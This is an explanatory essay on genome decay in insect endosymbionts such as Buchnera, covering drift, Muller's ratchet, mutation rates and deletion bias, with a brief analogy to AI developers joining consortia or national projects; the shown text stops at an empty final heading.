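# Genome decay and dependence in bacteria absorbed by host cells, and what they suggest about AI developers in consortia and national projects

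## Bacteria that live permanently inside host cells

An endosymbiont is an organism that lives inside the body or cells of another organism, its host. The textbook example is *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives in aphids, which are small insects that drink plant sap. Bennett and Moran (2015) report in *Heritable symbiosis* that almost all of the roughly 5,000 known aphid species carry it.

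Aphids need the bacterium *Buchnera* because they feed on phloem sap, the fluid that carries sugar around a plant, which contains very little protein or anything an animal could turn into protein. Animals build proteins from amino acids but cannot make nine or ten of them, called the essential amino acids. *Symbiont‐Derived Key Innovations Across the Diversity and Diets of Herbivorous Insects* (Russell, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compiled nutrient data for 20 insect foods. Phloem sap was less than 1% nitrogen by dry weight, compared with 9 to 13% for animal tissue. Amino acids contain nitrogen, so these figures are a rough guide to how much of them each contains. The sap also had too little of each of the six B vitamins for which the paper had data. *Buchnera* makes the missing amino acids and some of the vitamins.

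*Buchnera* bacteria live in bacteriocytes, specialised cells in the aphid's abdomen. A mature aphid has about sixty to eighty of these cells and, on one estimate, 5.6 million *Buchnera*. The aphid embryo sets the cells aside before any bacteria reach them. The mother then passes some of her own bacteria to the embryos developing inside her, which biologists call vertical transmission. The partnership is obligate on both sides, since *Buchnera* cannot live outside aphids and aphids that lose it produce few or no young.

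The age of the partnership between aphids and *Buchnera* is uncertain. Aphid fossils are too scarce to settle it, so researchers estimate it from DNA. They count the differences between the bacteria of two aphid lineages and convert them into years, using a split whose date they think they know. *Macroevolutionary Patterns in the Aphidini Aphids* recounts how an early estimate from a single *Buchnera* gene put the common ancestor of living aphids at 160 to 280 million years ago. A later recalculation, calibrated with two gall-making aphids, reduced that to 84 to 99 million. Bennett and Moran use 150 million. A range of 150 to 200 million years is a reasonable middle estimate, but only a rough one.

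The route of transmission is better established than the date. If mothers have always passed the bacteria to their daughters, the family tree of *Buchnera* should have the same shape as that of aphids, and it largely does. *Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts* found general agreement from the level of individuals up to that of tribes, with a few mismatches. For example, the bacteria of the subfamily Lachninae occupy a different position on the bacterial tree than their hosts do on the aphid tree. Within that subfamily, though, the two trees agree, and *Insect-bacteria parallel evolution in multiple-co-obligate-aphid association* interprets this as evidence of a single ancient infection followed by stable inheritance.

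The size of the bacterium's genome, the whole of its DNA, has drawn the most attention. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for one working part of a cell, usually a protein. The standard laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*, a relative of *Buchnera* that can live on its own, has about 4,300 protein-coding genes on some 4.6 million base pairs (the units of DNA length). *Twenty-nine newly sequenced genomes and a comprehensive genome dataset* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) lists 582 protein-coding genes on 640,681 base pairs for the *Buchnera* of the pea aphid. That is about a seventh as many genes as *E. coli* has. The paper's 90 *Buchnera* genomes range from 395,344 to 671,355 base pairs, and the smallest has 368 protein-coding genes.

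According to an earlier analysis that Lu and colleagues cite, the last common ancestor of living *Buchnera* had at least 616 protein-coding genes. If the free-living ancestor had a genome similar to that of *E. coli*, most of the gene loss happened before today's aphid lineages separated.

### What insects gained

Inherited bacteria have made it possible for many groups of insects, including aphids, to live on sap. Bennett and Moran's figures for eight of these groups add up to more than 56,000 described species, including over 20,000 leafhoppers, 13,000 planthoppers and 8,000 scale insects. The rest are aphids, cicadas, spittlebugs, psyllids and whiteflies. The ancestors of these insects were among the first animals to feed on vascular plants, and they spread as those plants spread. A symbiont does not guarantee such success. Moss bugs and their relatives are about as old and also have an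 obligate symbiont, but they feed on certain mosses and number about 24 species.

Diet predicts which insects have such partners. Among the families that Russell and colleagues class as mainly phloem feeders, 94.3% have a known obligate symbiont. Leaves are a reasonable source of amino acids and B vitamins, and leaf-chewing insects mostly live without obligate symbionts. This is why over half of all plant-eating insect species seem to need none. The Typhlocybinae, a subfamily of leafhoppers, switched from sap to the contents of leaf cells and no longer have the symbionts of their ancestors.

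Cornwallis, van ‘t Padje and colleagues (2023), in *Symbioses shape feeding niches and diversification across insects*, tested whether insects acquired bacteria because their diets were poor or moved to poorer diets after acquiring them. They used data on 402 insect families to reconstruct what the families' ancestors probably ate, and found little sign that diets were short of vitamins B5 and B9 before the symbionts arrived. The shift to poor diets came afterwards, and for B5 it happened at about 30 times the rate seen in lineages without obligate symbionts. Some of the symbioses began more than 300 million years ago, so the reconstructions depend heavily on the model. Still, the result fits the view that symbionts allowed insects to live in new ways, and did not only help those already struggling on poor diets.

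The same study found that plant-eating families with obligate symbionts have 15 times as many species as those without them. That figure doesn't cover aphids, because Cornwallis and colleagues put sap specialists in separate categories and used "herbivores" for insects that eat a variety of plant parts. Sap feeders would be hard to compare in any case, since over 90% of their species have obligate symbionts. Blood feeders show the opposite pattern, with about eight times fewer species than the average family. So symbionts benefit a host lineage by giving it access to a food, and how many species result depends on the food.

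### Mutation, selection and chance

Population genetics helps explain how *Buchnera* came to have so few genes. A mutation is a change in DNA, most often a copying error. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, because a random change to a working part seldom improves it.

Natural selection tends to preserve the *Buchnera* genes that aphids need. If a mutation breaks a gene for making an amino acid, aphids full of the mutant bacteria are less well fed and have fewer daughters, so the broken gene tends to disappear. Russell and colleagues found signs of this in symbiont genomes. Several of the gene sets for making essential amino acids are less complete in older lineages of symbionts whose insect hosts feed on seeds or blood, which are fairly rich in nitrogen, but not in older lineages whose hosts feed on phloem, as aphids do. The study's measure of age is crude, since it relies on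 how far one gene has diverged from its counterpart in free-living bacteria. Selection has kept these genes for tens of millions of years where the host needs what they produce.

Genetic drift is random change in the frequency of gene variants. If a ladybird eats one aphid and misses the next, the bacteria in the surviving aphid leave descendants whatever genes they carry. Enough such accidents can bring even a harmful variant to fixation, the point at which it has replaced every other version in the population.

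How far chance can override selection depends on the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift as the real one. As a rule of thumb, selection determines a mutation's fate only if its effect on reproduction, *s*, is larger than about 1/*N*ₑ. For example, a mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by one in 10,000 has an *s* of 0.0001. Selection will almost certainly remove it from a population with an *N*ₑ of one million, but if *N*ₑ is 1,000, it is nearly as likely to reach fixation as a mutation with no effect.

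Effective population size (*N*ₑ) is usually well below a head count, partly because of bottlenecks, which are sharp temporary falls in numbers. Over several generations, *N*ₑ is close to the harmonic mean of the population sizes, which the smallest values dominate. Nine generations at one million and one at 1,000 give an *N*ₑ of about 9,900, although the ordinary average is about 900,000. *Buchnera* goes through a bottleneck every time an aphid passes a small sample of bacteria to an embryo, so the millions of bacteria in one adult raise *N*ₑ much less than a head count would imply. Bennett and Moran point out that the genetic population size of an inherited symbiont comes to depend largely on the number of hosts, and animals have far smaller populations than free-living bacteria.

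Recombination, the exchange of DNA between lineages, can undo damage because a bacterium with a broken gene may pick up a working copy from another cell. *Buchnera* passes only from mother to young, so the bacteria of one aphid family hardly ever come into contact with those of another, and Bennett and Moran describe most inherited symbionts as strictly clonal. Without recombination, harmful mutations build up in practically irreversible steps, a process geneticists call Muller's ratchet.

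Other symbionts are transmitted horizontally, meaning that hosts acquire them from unrelated hosts or from the environment. Young Hawaiian bobtail squid take up the light-producing bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* from seawater, where it also lives on its own. Bacteria with a life outside the host can keep large populations and continue exchanging DNA, and Bennett and Moran state explicitly that their account of decay does not apply to them. *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) compared 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria and found that hosts suffered most from losing symbionts that were both inherited and a source of nutrients. This correlation does not show whether inheritance or the host's dependence came first.

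### Unions of relatives and unions of strangers

Some evolutionary biologists class the union of aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria as a major evolutionary transition, like the origin of animals. In such a transition, units that once reproduced independently become parts of a new, larger individual. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions: the parts can now reproduce only within the larger unit, and they conflict so little that the whole behaves as a single organism for the purposes of natural selection. They judge that *Buchnera* in aphids meets both conditions. Beans and the nitrogen-fixing bacteria in their roots meet neither, since the plant can grow without the bacteria and uncooperative strains can do well at its expense. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions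 in Individuality*, use different criteria but also consider the aphid's transition complete, because aphid and bacterium share one metabolism and one line of descent.

Bennett and Moran are less sure that conflict is absent. A mutant *Buchnera* that divides faster inside its aphid could make up a larger share of the bacteria passed to the next generation, even if the aphid has fewer young as a result. Selection among aphids limits this, because families full of such mutants die out sooner, but it does not stop new mutants from arising. Aphids also produce small proteins in and around the bacteriocytes that resemble those other animals use against infections, which suggests that the host is still containing its partner. Nobody disputes the dependence, and the disagreement about conflict is partly over how little counts as negligible.

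Transitions come in two kinds, which the biologist David Queller named fraternal and egalitarian. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* and most other recent work still use his terms. Fraternal transitions unite relatives. The standard example is an animal's body, in which the daughter cells of one fertilised egg stay together and take on different tasks. Egalitarian transitions unite unrelated partners. The eukaryotic cell, the type that makes up all animals, plants and fungi, arose this way when one microbe took in another, whose descendants are the mitochondria that now supply the cell with energy. The union of aphids and *Buchnera* is also egalitarian.

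A skin cell will never found a new animal, but egg or sperm cells in the same body also carry its genes and pass them to the next generation, so the lineage loses nothing when the skin cell does not reproduce. An absorbed bacterium, by contrast, brings its own genes and abilities, and its lineage has to keep copying itself inside the host. If one of its genes breaks, the host has no spare copy to replace it, and if the host already supplies what the gene was for, selection does little to preserve it. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes the general pattern as one in which lower-level units lose much of their autonomy and tie their reproduction to that of the whole.

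Theorists have asked why any organism would evolve to depend on a host. *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis* discusses the argument that partners should rarely give up their "evolutionary sovereignty", because doing so requires their interests to coincide completely, which is impossible while either partner spends part of its life away from the other. *Buchnera* spends its whole life with its host. It can no longer reproduce alone, and because it has lost most of its ancestral genes, it has no obvious way to regain that ability.

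AI developers could also become part of something larger, such as a consortium or a national project that takes charge of some of their staff, computing, security or decisions. Rainey extends the theory of transitions to unions between people and AI systems, not to the organisations that build those systems. For these organisations the comparison is only an analogy, but it raises the question of whether a developer that no longer had to do everything for itself would lose abilities it could not easily rebuild, and whether its partners would come to depend on the abilities it kept.

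## How harmful mutations become fixed

A harmful mutation in *Buchnera* starts as a copying error in one bacterium among the millions in an aphid. For the mutation to become fixed, that bacterium's descendants have to get into an embryo, replace the other *Buchnera* in that line of aphids, and spread with those aphids through the rest of the population. All of this can happen by chance, and replacement within a line of aphids is especially easy because each new aphid inherits few bacteria.

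### From one bacterium to a line of aphids

To estimate the effective population size of *Buchnera* inside its host, Perreau, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Strong within-host selection in a maternally inherited obligate symbiont*, bred lines of pea aphids that carried two closely related variants of the bacterium side by side. They sequenced bacterial DNA from successive generations and tracked each variant's share. The shares fluctuate more from mother to daughter when fewer bacteria contribute to the next generation, and the fluctuations they measured gave an estimate of between 10 and 20.

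The number of bacteria that enter the embryo is much higher than the effective population size. Russell and Cavanaugh (2017), in *Intrahost Genetic Diversity of Bacterial Symbionts*, write that hosts with vertical transmission often pass on hundreds or thousands of symbionts. The effective size is smaller because some of these bacteria leave many descendants and others leave none.

Suppose that a tenth of a mother's *Buchnera* carry a mutation and that each embryo receives 15 bacteria at random. About 21% of the embryos will receive no mutants, and about 18% will receive at least twice the mother's proportion of mutants. With an effective population size of 15, a line of aphids loses about a fifteenth of the diversity among its *Buchnera* in each generation, and half of it in about ten generations. One variant soon replaces the rest, and that variant may carry a harmful mutation.

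Some evidence suggests that diversity can last longer than this. *Host-specific co-evolution likely driven by diet in Buchnera aphidicola* found more than one *Buchnera* genotype inside single aphids of the species *Diuraphis noxia*, a pest of wheat and barley. American and South African populations, separated for at least 40 years, had the same variants at 15 DNA sites. With an effective size of 15, chance should have removed such variation long before then. Either the bottleneck is wider in this species, selection maintains several variants, or the same mutations have arisen more than once.

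Once a damaged *Buchnera* gene has taken over in one line of aphids, an intact copy is unlikely to arrive from another line. Comparisons of *Buchnera* with mitochondria, which aphids also inherit from their mothers, show no sign that the bacteria move between lines, even within a single aphid species.

Population geneticists have a formula for the chance that one new mutation will reach fixation. For organisms with a single copy of each gene, such as bacteria, it is approximately

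*P* = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

Here *N* is the effective population size, e is about 2.718, and *s* is the mutation's effect on reproduction, which is negative if the mutation is harmful. A mutation with no effect has a 1/*N* chance of becoming fixed, because each of the *N* copies of the gene is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later copies. The table gives the results for a mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by one in a thousand (*s* = −0.001).

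| Effective population size | Chance of fixation, harmful mutation | Chance of fixation, mutation with no effect | Harmful as a share of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.00031 | 0.001 | 31% |
| 10,000 | about 4 in a trillion | 0.0001 | practically zero |

At an effective population size of 15, selection has almost no influence on such a mutation. Even a mutation that reduces the number of offspring by a tenth is about a sixth as likely to become fixed as one with no effect. This applies only to bacteria replacing one another within one line of aphids. Selection among the aphids, whose populations are much larger, can still remove the damaged line.

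A larger population also produces more new mutations. For mutations with no effect, this exactly offsets their smaller chance of fixation. If each gene copy mutates at a rate *μ*, a population of *N* gene copies produces *Nμ* new mutations per generation. A fraction 1/*N* of them reach fixation, so mutations with no effect become fixed at rate *μ* whatever the population size. Biologists can therefore estimate the mutation rate from DNA changes that have no effect. If harmful mutations become fixed at nearly the same rate as mutations with no effect, selection is removing few of them.

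### Muller's ratchet

Without recombination, a bacterium passes on its whole genome, including all of its harmful mutations. Some genomes in a population have none, some have one, and others have several. Selection continually removes the more heavily mutated genomes while new mutations produce more of them.

Let *U* be the average number of new harmful mutations per genome in each generation, and let *s* now stand for the size of the harm done by each, as a positive number. If every mutation reduces reproduction by the same proportion, a large population settles into a balance in which the average genome carries *U*/*s* harmful mutations. The number of individuals with none is then

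*N* e^(−*U*/*s*)

With *U* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.02, the average genome carries five mutations and about 0.7% of genomes carry none. The expected number of mutation-free individuals is 67 in a population of 10,000 but only 0.67 in a population of 100, which will often have none.

The 67 individuals leave more offspring than average, but about 10% of those offspring acquire a new mutation and drop out of the group. These effects cancel, so the group stays about the same size, though with only 67 members it also varies by chance. If none of them leaves a mutation-free descendant in one generation, the group disappears. The best genomes in the population then carry one harmful mutation each, and only a new mutation that exactly reverses the old one can restore a mutation-free genome, which is so improbable that most models leave it out.

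The loss of the least-mutated group is one turn of Muller's ratchet. Genomes with one mutation become the new least-mutated group, settle at about 67 individuals and face the same risk. They may not all carry the same mutation at first, but eventually the whole population descends from one of them, and that individual's mutation becomes fixed. If the damage also shrinks the population, the next turn comes sooner, and the population may eventually die out. Geneticists call this acceleration mutational meltdown.

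Recombination can stop the ratchet, because an exchange between two genomes with different mutations can produce one with neither. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller’s Ratchet* examined this in a model of bacteria that take up DNA from dead cells. This DNA carries on average one more harmful mutation per genome than that of the living population, so uptake usually does more harm than good. But uptake occasionally recreates the least-mutated group, and if it is frequent enough, harmful mutations stop accumulating. The rate of uptake needed to stop them was lower in larger populations.

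The value of 0.1 for *U* is convenient for illustration but probably high for a bacterium. An experimental estimate for *E. coli* is more than 0.0002 harmful mutations per cell per generation. If the true rate is close to that minimum and *s* is still 0.02, 99% of genomes are free of harmful mutations and the ratchet hardly turns in a large population. The ratchet matters mainly for much milder mutations. With *s* = 0.0001, only about 14% of genomes would be free of them. At an effective size of 15, selection against such mild mutations is too weak to maintain the balance that the formula assumes, so they drift.

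The ratchet and genetic drift are related but distinct. Drift can fix a harmful mutation in any small population, with or without recombination, whereas the ratchet requires that recombination be absent or rare. *Buchnera* populations are small and recombine rarely or never, so both processes can operate, and the DNA of living bacteria rarely shows whether drift or the ratchet did more of the damage. Nancy Moran, the biologist who brought the ratchet into the study of symbionts, said in an interview (Sridhar 2019, *Revisiting Moran 1996*) that some population geneticists had disliked her original paper because of her "muddiness" about the distinction.

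### Signs of damage in symbiont DNA

Moran (1996), *Accelerated evolution and Muller's rachet in endosymbiotic bacteria*, reasoned that if mildly harmful mutations are common enough and build up in inherited symbionts, their genes should change faster than the same genes in free-living relatives.

The gene for 16S ribosomal RNA provided the first test. All bacteria have this RNA, which forms much of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins. Moran compared symbionts with their closest free-living relatives, using a more distant bacterium as a reference. Two sister lineages have had the same time to evolve since they split, so if one is further from the reference, its gene has evolved faster, and no fossil date is needed to show this. She used every suitable case she could find in GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences. These were five groups of symbionts that had arisen independently,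 including the bacteria of aphids, and in all five the gene had evolved faster than in free-living relatives.

The second test used genes that code for proteins, for which Moran had data only from *Buchnera*. Several three-letter combinations of DNA can specify the same amino acid, so some mutations are silent: they leave the protein unchanged and have little or no effect on reproduction. A higher mutation rate should make silent and protein-changing mutations accumulate faster to the same degree. In *Buchnera* the increase was mainly in protein-changing mutations, as expected if selection was failing to remove harmful ones. This result also counted against the explanation that selection for a different chemical composition of the DNA had driven the changes, because such selection would affect silent sites too.

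An excess of protein-changing mutations does not prove that the changes are harmful, because adaptation to a new environment also changes a bacterium's proteins. Ribosomal RNA allows a more direct test. Pairing between its bases holds the molecule in a folded shape, and researchers can calculate from the sequence how stable that shape should be. Lambert and Moran (1998), in *Deleterious mutations destabilize ribosomal RNA in endosymbiotic bacteria*, did this for six inherited lineages and found their ribosomal RNA less stable than that of free-living relatives. Five were symbionts of aphids, tsetse flies, mealybugs, whiteflies and carpenter ants. The sixth was *Wolbachia pipientis*, which is also passed on by mothers but disrupts its hosts' reproduction. Since ribosomes do the same job in inherited and free-living bacteria, a weaker structure is hard to explain as an adaptation.

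A later computational study predicted that the proteins of *Buchnera* and other intracellular bacteria also fold less efficiently than those of free-living bacteria. Both results are calculated from sequences and do not measure how well the living bacteria work. Paul Baumann, the microbiologist who produced much of the early sequence data, was sceptical of Moran's argument that harmful mutations had built up. She recalled in the interview with Sridhar that he thought the symbiosis of aphids and *Buchnera* "seemed to work just fine". It may work despite such mutations because the bacteria compensate for the damage. *Buchnera* produces unusually large amounts of a protein that helps other proteins fold.

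Researchers can also watch the damage accumulate in the laboratory. They grow a colony on a plate from a single bacterium, start the next colony from one of its cells, and repeat. A colony takes about 25 generations to reach 100 million cells, and each transfer then reduces the population to one. Selection has little opportunity to act, because any mutation in the chosen cell is immediately present in the whole population, as long as the cell can still form a colony. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* recounts that *Salmonella* lineages that could not acquire DNA from other bacteria accumulated harmful mutations. Some lost the ability to make an amino acid. In an earlier experiment of this kind, twenty lineages of Φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, also became significantly less fit.

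The same paper shows how well selection preserves useful genes in bacteria that are not confined to a host's family line. *E. coli* needs each of 59 genes to make all its amino acids, and mutations inactivate each gene about once in every one to ten million generations. Across all 59, that is one loss for every 17,000 to 170,000 cell divisions, so in a large population some cells are constantly losing one. Yet strains from patients and from nature can generally still make all their amino acids, while *Shigella*, a group of close relatives that live only in humans, usually cannot.

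The experiments show that severe bottlenecks are enough to cause decay in bacteria. Conditions in the experiments are harsher than in nature, since a one-cell bottleneck is narrower than the one *Buchnera* goes through, and no host's survival depends on a colony on a plate.

### Selection within an aphid and among aphids

The conflict Bennett and Moran describe, between selection among the bacteria inside an aphid and selection among aphids, arises only for some genes. Making an essential amino acid takes energy and materials that a bacterium could use to divide, so a mutant that has stopped making it may replace its neighbours, which would harm the aphid. But a mutation that damages the ribosome slows the bacterium as well as harming the host, so both kinds of selection work against it.

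The number of bacteria that pass to each embryo affects these cases in opposite ways. A large inoculum (the bacteria that found the new population) preserves variety within the aphid. Selection among the bacteria then removes those with damaged ribosomes, but it also favours mutants that have stopped feeding the host. A small inoculum makes the *Buchnera* within each aphid nearly identical, so fast-dividing mutants have few bacteria of other types to outcompete. It also makes aphid families differ more from each other, which makes selection among families more effective. But mutations that mildly damage the ribosome, or any other part that both partners need, drift to fixation more easily within families. Claude Rispe and Nancy Moran modelled selection at both levels in 2000 and found no inoculum size that was best for all genes.

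Until recently, biologists could only guess how strong selection within an aphid was. In the experiment by Perreau and colleagues, the fitness difference between two closely related variants was as high as 0.5 per aphid generation. If that means one variant leaves 50% more descendants than the other, it can go from 10% to 90% of an aphid line's *Buchnera* in about eleven generations. Differences this large overcome drift even at an effective population size of 10 to 20, where selection determines a variant's fate only if the variant changes reproduction by more than roughly 5 to 10%.

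Whether this selection helped the aphids depended on the variants. In one pair, the variant favored within aphids changed with temperature, and selection among aphids favored the same one. In another, a new mutant had a strong advantage within its hosts at every temperature tested but made no detectable difference to the aphids in the laboratory. Neither case shows a *Buchnera* mutant spreading while harming its host, but the second shows that a new mutation can sweep quickly through a line of aphids for reasons unrelated to the aphids' needs. This also complicates Moran's argument from protein-changing mutations, because some of the excess in *Buchnera* could come from mutations that helped the bacterium and had little effect on the host.

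O'Fallon (2008), in *Population Structure, Levels of Selection, and the Evolution of Intracellular Symbionts*, argued that harmful mutations accumulate because of this whole arrangement, and that researchers had put too much weight on small population size or high mutation rates. In his mathematical model, as horizontal transmission (movement of symbionts between unrelated hosts) became rarer, mutations became fixed faster, and those that did were more harmful. Below a critical level of horizontal transmission, selection could no longer remove harmful mutations effectively, and the symbionts' fitness was expected to decline over time.

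That critical level varied from gene to gene, depending on how closely the interests of host and bacterium coincided. This may help explain why symbionts keep some genes and lose others. *Buchnera* has practically no horizontal transmission, so it should be below the critical level for any gene that has one. Since it has still kept many working genes for more than 80 million years, selection among aphids must be strong enough to preserve at least the genes aphids need to reproduce.

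### The case for higher mutation rates

The genes of symbionts could also evolve faster because more mutations occur. *Acceleration of genomic evolution caused by enhanced mutation rate in endocellular symbionts* (2002) compared the complete genomes of *Buchnera* and of a mitochondrion from a single-celled organism with those of their close relatives. The amino acids in the symbionts' proteins had changed about twice as fast, and the increase was similar in genes with very different functions. The paper therefore concluded that a higher mutation rate was the main cause and that neither Muller's ratchet nor the drift of slightly harmful mutations was enough to explain the increase. It did not rule out weaker selection as an additional cause.

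Silent changes offer a way to check this, since they should increase in line with the mutation rate. *Genome-Wide Functional Divergence after the Symbiosis of Proteobacteria with Insects* compared two *Buchnera* genomes with those of two free-living bacteria, *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which split from each other at about the same time as the *Buchnera* pair. The *Buchnera* pair had about 3.3 times as many silent changes and 5.1 times as many protein-changing ones. If silent changes are a fair measure of mutation, a threefold higher mutation rate explains most of the acceleration, and weaker selection or adaptation would account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

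Other estimates of the mutation rate vary widely. Silva and Santos-Garcia (2015), in *Slow and Fast Evolving Endosymbiont Lineages*, cite early work in which silent changes in *Buchnera* were only slightly more frequent than in free-living relatives, and a later estimate from two genes that was ten times higher per year. The results depend on which genes researchers choose and how they date the split between the species. Free-living bacteria may also favour some three-letter combinations over others, which would slow their silent changes and make the mutation rate of *Buchnera* look higher than it is.

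A uniform increase across the genome is also consistent with weaker selection, because a smaller effective population size makes selection less effective for every gene, just as a higher mutation rate adds mutations to every gene. The unstable ribosomal RNA is harder to explain by mutation alone, because effective selection would have removed most of the destabilising changes however often they arose.

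A higher mutation rate would also make the ratchet turn faster, because the expected number of individuals without harmful mutations falls exponentially as the rate rises. In the earlier example, a population of 10,000 with *U* = 0.1 had about 67 such individuals. If *U* doubles to 0.2, the expected number falls to 0.45. Many symbionts have lost DNA repair genes, and drift can fix these losses like any other harmful mutation. Genome decay may therefore be partly responsible for the high mutation rates that accelerate it.

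Most biologists now think that both causes contribute. Moran said in 2019 that dozens of vertically transmitted symbionts had since shown the accelerated evolution she had first found in a handful, and that her general conclusion had strong support. The review *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* calls Muller's ratchet one of the most widely accepted explanations for the small genomes of bacteria that live in hosts, but considers the mechanisms "far from established". The acceleration is well documented, and the relative importance of its causes probably varies among symbionts.

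### Why the oldest symbionts survive

Some symbionts have lived in insects for more than 250 million years, but the oldest should have died out if harmful mutations kept accumulating at a constant rate. Allen, Light and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts* that selection becomes stronger as damage accumulates and eventually slows the ratchet.

They tested this with *Riesia*, a bacterium that lives in the lice of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. To date the partnership, they examined a related louse from an Old World monkey. Its symbiont belonged to a different bacterial lineage, so *Riesia* must have entered its hosts after the two groups of lice separated, at most 25 million years ago. The partnership is at least about 13 million years old and was the youngest of its kind then known. The 16S ribosomal RNA gene of *Riesia* changed by 19 to 34% per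 50 million years, compared with 1 to 2% for *Buchnera* and other old symbionts. Across the insect symbionts in the study, the age of the partnership accounted for 78% of the variation in rate, and the rates levelled off after about 100 million years.

Harmful mutations could produce this pattern if each one does more damage in a bacterium that already has many. Suppose a mutation reduces reproduction by 0.1% in a genome with few harmful mutations, but by 0.3% in one with many. In a population with an effective size of 1,000, its chance of fixation would drop from about a third of a neutral mutation's chance to less than 2% of it. The ratchet would slow sharply without any change in population size.

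The correlation is weaker evidence than the 78% figure suggests. Each rate is an amount of change divided by the time since two species split, and older partnerships generally have older splits. Rates would therefore decline somewhat with age even if the amount of change were unrelated to age. The lineages available for study are also survivors. If symbionts that decay quickly tend to die out or be replaced by other bacteria, those that remain after 200 million years will mostly be slow ones, even if no lineage ever slowed down. Allen and colleagues mention that differences in effective population size could also explain the result, an explanation they could not test. They also report an exception in two groups of weevil symbionts, which evolve at about the same rate although one has been in its hosts for 75 million years longer.

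Protein-coding genes allow a better test of the proposal than ribosomal RNA does, because some of their mutations are silent, meaning they leave the protein unchanged. If selection against harmful mutations grows stronger with age, protein-changing mutations should accumulate more slowly while silent ones accumulate at the same rate. Silva and Santos-Garcia compared both in nine lineages of symbionts from ants, whiteflies and leafhoppers. The older groups evolved more slowly, but both kinds of mutation accumulated more slowly in them. In the fastest lineage, an ant symbiont, silent changes accumulated about 600 times as fast as in the slowest, *Sulcia*, and protein-changing ones about 140 times as fast.

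*Sulcia* shares some of its hosts, leafhoppers known as sharpshooters, with a more recent symbiont called *Baumannia*. In two of these host species, over the same period, *Baumannia* accumulated 89 times as many silent changes per gene as *Sulcia* and 28 times as many protein-changing ones. The size of the insect populations cannot explain the difference, since it is the same for both bacteria. There is also no sign that selection is stricter in *Sulcia*. The ratio of protein-changing to silent changes falls when selection removes more harmful mutations, and it was about 0.3 in *Sulcia* but, based on average rates, below 0.1 in the other eight lineages.

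These figures suggest that old symbionts slow down mainly because fewer mutations arise each year. They may divide less often and so make fewer copying errors, or their hosts may supply proteins that help repair their DNA. Silva and Santos-Garcia consider both possible, and since insects would benefit from either, selection among hosts could have favoured them. *Genome Evolution in the Primary Endosymbiont of Whiteflies* reached a similar conclusion. Four lineages of the whitefly symbiont evolved at different speeds but had nearly the same ratio of protein-changing to silent changes, 0.06 to 0.07, which suggested that they differed in mutation rate or generation time. Selection may still limit the ratchet by reducing the supply of new mutations.

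Stricter selection may matter more in the early stages. *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria* (Boyd, James and colleagues, 2024) studied pigeon and dove lice, whose ancestors repeatedly acquired closely related bacteria of the genus *Sodalis*, so that each acquisition was in effect a repeat of the same experiment. The further a symbiont had diverged from its free-living relative, the lower its ratio of protein-changing to silent changes, and divergence accounted for 81% of the variation in that ratio.

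One would expect this result if selection tightens as symbionts decay, but adaptation could also explain it. Bacteria that have just moved into a louse may undergo a burst of adaptive protein changes, after which the ratio would fall even if selection against damage stayed equally strong. Divergence was also a poor guide to age, since it showed no significant relationship with time in the few pairs of symbionts that could be dated. And the ratio came from only the 297 genes, out of 3,932 in the free-living relative, that all these symbionts had kept intact. One would expect selection to protect those genes better than the thousands that some or all of the lineages had lost.

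## How genes and repair systems are lost

A *Buchnera* gene is at risk once the host supplies what the gene used to provide. Eventually a mutation disables the gene, and deletions then remove what is left of it. Other genes disappear along with dozens of their neighbours in one large deletion. DNA repair genes can be lost in either of these ways, and losing them makes further damage more likely.

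### From a working gene to none

If a gene for making a nutrient breaks in a free-living bacterium, the mutant cannot grow where the nutrient is scarce, and selection removes it. Inside a host cell where the nutrient is plentiful, the mutant can absorb it and grow as well as its neighbours, so selection no longer preserves the gene. Biologists call this relaxed selection. The small, isolated populations of symbionts weaken selection further, as *Repeated horizontal acquisition of lagriamide-producing symbionts in Lagriinae beetles* notes, so even a gene that is still of some use can disappear.

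Losing a single base pair can disable a gene. Cells read a gene's bases in groups of three, so one missing base shifts every later group and usually produces a useless protein. The gene becomes a pseudogene, which resembles a working gene but no longer functions. At first, a mutation that put the base back could revive it, but this becomes practically impossible as more mutations accumulate.

Mira, Ochman and Moran (2001), in *Deletional bias and the evolution of bacterial genomes*, examined what happens to pseudogenes next. They compared pseudogenes from a wide range of bacteria with working versions of the same genes in close relatives. Because a pseudogene does nothing, selection should not act on small changes in it, so the changes should reflect how often each kind of mutation arises. In every group, deletions were more frequent than insertions and removed more DNA than insertions added.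 Half of the deletions were three base pairs or shorter. The comparison could not include deletions of whole genes, so it probably understates how much DNA bacteria lose.

This deletion bias also affects free-living bacteria, and it helps explain why bacteria in general carry little useless DNA. Free-living bacteria offset the bias because selection protects more of their genes and they acquire new ones from other bacteria. Selection protects an inherited symbiont's genes less, and the symbiont acquires almost no new ones, so the same bias shrinks its genome.

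Small deletions erode functionless DNA slowly. One *Buchnera* pseudogene, *cmk*, has the same 16-base-pair deletion in the bacteria of two aphid species that separated at least 50 million years ago. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestor already had the deletion and the pseudogene has shortened little since. *Chance and necessity in the genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria of insects* cites an estimate that *Buchnera* loses about 2.9 in every 100 million base pairs per year. If that rate applied to all functionless DNA, a pseudogene would lose half its length in about 24 million years, so *cmk* has lasted longer than expected.

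### Large deletions and gradual erosion

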